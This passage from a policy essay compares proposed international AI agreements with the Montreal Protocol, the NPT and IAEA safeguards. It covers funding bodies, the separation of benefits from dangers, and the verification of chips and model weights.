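|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sides recognise the harm | Yes for new arsenals, less for existing ones | Yes | Yes, but costs and damage fall unevenly | Yes | In speeches, with no agreement on how likely it is |
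| A cheap substitute exists | Alliances, for some countries | Yes | Increasingly | Not needed | Yes for an untested model, no for a limit on training |
| A joint body pays | Yes, modestly | Yes | For a small share | Planned, through the WHO | No |
| Benefits are separable from the danger | Medicine and farming yes, enrichment no | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Many applications yes, the strongest open weights no |
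| Outsiders can check | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Untested | Large data centres partly, safety tests hardly |

#### A recognised harm

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole alarmed rich countries into acting, but it was not enough to persuade China to join. Pfluger quotes a Chinese environmental official who said that his country's people would suffer most from ozone loss but that China would keep producing the chemicals. China joined when funding became available. Its environment agency also gained staff and authority from running the programme, and its exporters wanted to keep their markets.

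Governments have no evidence of AI's dangers as clear as the ozone hole. The UN's scientific panel bases its warnings about loss of control largely on laboratory tests, which governments can interpret differently. A serious accident might settle the argument, but Sastry and colleagues point out that the nuclear rules grew out of international crises, and they want governments to act earlier on AI.

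#### Cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol required countries to phase out CFCs, but people didn't have to give up refrigeration, because refrigerators can work without them. Some large manufacturers also expected to profit from the replacements.

A duty to test AI models is fairly similar to the ozone case, because a tested model is about as useful as an untested one, and a fund could cover the developer's loss of some time and money. A cap on training is different because a company has no cheap substitute for a more capable model it was forbidden to build, and the military or commercial advantage that model might have brought is hard to price. The ozone precedent therefore supports a bargain over testing and incident reporting much better than one over limits on development.

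#### Money through a joint body

The ozone money did more than the IAEA's technical cooperation money, though the two programmes are of broadly similar size, even allowing for the greater buying power of older dollars. The Multilateral Fund has approved about $128 million a year on average since 1991, while the IAEA programme had about €111 million a year between 2015 and 2024. The Fund's money went directly into replacing the banned chemicals, whereas the IAEA programme supports projects such as cancer clinics, which do nothing to keep a country from building a bomb.

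The Fund's decision-making also helped. Its first executive committee had seven members from developing countries and seven from the others, with Finland in the chair and Mexico as deputy, so neither group could easily use the money against the other. AI capacity building has no such body. China and the United States run their own programmes, and the UN's AI fund, for which Secretary-General António Guterres sought $3 billion in February 2026, was still a proposal in July. An AI fund modelled on the ozone one would pay for what countries need to comply, such as testing laboratories and incident-response teams, and China and the United States would both contribute.

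Penalties for staying out mattered as well. Members of the Protocol had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stop exporting to them. India disliked the agreement but joined partly to escape these bans. Pfluger concludes that other bargains probably won't follow the ozone model unless they combine clear payments with a credible threat of sanctions. A country that stayed out of an AI agreement could still download open models and, increasingly, buy Chinese chips. The threat of sanctions would be much stronger if both leading countries were members.

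Donors may also resist the comparison. At the London meeting, the delegate of a major potential contributor accepted the Fund only on the understanding that it would set no precedent for other negotiations.

#### Separating the benefit from the danger

Article V of the NPT promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, at the lowest possible price. Nobody could separate this benefit from the danger, because a device that digs a canal can also destroy a city. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. The members never put the article into practice.

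Uranium enrichment remains in dispute because the same machines produce fuel for reactors and material for bombs. The Non-Aligned Movement claims a sovereign right to the full fuel cycle, including enrichment. China's foreign ministry makes a similar claim when it speaks of the foundational capabilities that every country needs to develop AI on its own. AI for storm warnings and crop advice is like nuclear medicine, and governments can share it freely. Methods for training frontier models, or the weights of a model with dangerous skills, are closer to enrichment.

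The nuclear record suggests that governments should narrowly define the access they promise before they call it a right. They could promise every country the use of capable models and the skills to check them, but not the means to build the next generation. Some governments will find that limit insulting, as Iran does with limits on its uranium enrichment, but a vaguer promise would only postpone the argument over what it covers.

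#### The speed of change

Slow institutions suited the ozone problem. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and members replenish the Multilateral Fund every three years. The next NPT review conference is in 2031. A ten-year grace period in an AI agreement would end several generations of models later, and a rule written for today's largest training runs might soon miss dangerous models that need far less computing power.

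One useful feature of the Montreal Protocol is that its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. The vote must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, and the result binds all members. Governments could let a joint committee update AI test standards in the same way. China and the United States would probably want a veto, and it might be reasonable to give them one.

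#### Private developers

A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and governments could regulate them through factory quotas and import rules. States or closely supervised utilities hold most nuclear material. AI developers are private companies with hundreds of millions of users, and some are richer than the governments that would receive the benefits. A promise by Washington to share access to American models would achieve little unless it bound the companies.

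The WHO's approach is more promising because the WHO signs contracts with the manufacturers themselves. An international body could likewise contract with AI companies for a fixed amount of model access for poor countries, in return for something the companies want, perhaps reports of misuse and failures from countries and languages that developers rarely see. Developing countries could offer this information now, even though they train no frontier models. They would need to agree on the terms before sharing the reports, since Indonesia's experience suggests that companies may otherwise take the information and sell the resulting fixes.

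#### Verification

The comparison between AI chips and uranium is the most developed in the literature. Sastry and colleagues note that both are hard to produce, that officials can measure their quantity and quality, and that each is an input to a process that can have safe or harmful results. Chips may even be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each type of export-controlled nuclear-related equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

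The analogy breaks down in three places:

- Uranium is radioactive, so inspectors can detect it at a border or in a dust sample. Chips give off no such signal.
- The level of enrichment shows fairly well what uranium is for, whereas a capable model has many uses and the computing power behind it does not reveal which ones.
- A published bomb design does not give anyone a bomb, because the builder still needs the material. Published model weights are the finished product, and a person with moderate skill can run them without the cluster that trained them.

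Sastry and colleagues call the release of model weights a significant limitation of the analogy and want controls in place before weights are widely available. A safeguards system for chips would cover the training of new models but not copies of models already released, so rules on release would have to come with the rules on compute.

Even good verification depends on continued consent. The IAEA has been unable to visit some key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026). The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties before the two countries bombed facilities under safeguards. A government deciding whether to let foreign inspectors list its data centres will want to know who else might use the list.
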